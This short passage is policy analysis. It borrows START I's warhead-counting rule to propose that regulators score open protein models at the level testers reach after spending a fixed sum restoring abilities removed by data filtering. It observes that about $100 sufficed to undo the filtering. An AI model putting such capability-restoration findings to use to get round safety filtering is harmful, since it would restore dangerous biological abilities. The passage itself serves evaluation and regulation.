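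The treaties suggest a partial remedy. START I's 40 per cent rule counted some large missiles as carrying more warheads than they had flown with, because they had room for more. A regulator could likewise count an open model at the score it reaches after testers spend a fixed sum on restoring the ability. The result would depend on the sum. With $100, testers could have brought every filtered protein model back to the unfiltered level on the main measures, so filtering would not have lowered the counted scores. With $10, it would still have lowered the largest model's score. The sum would have to match what a serious attacker could spend over the years the model stays in circulation. To run the test, the regulator would also have to create the dangerous version itself.
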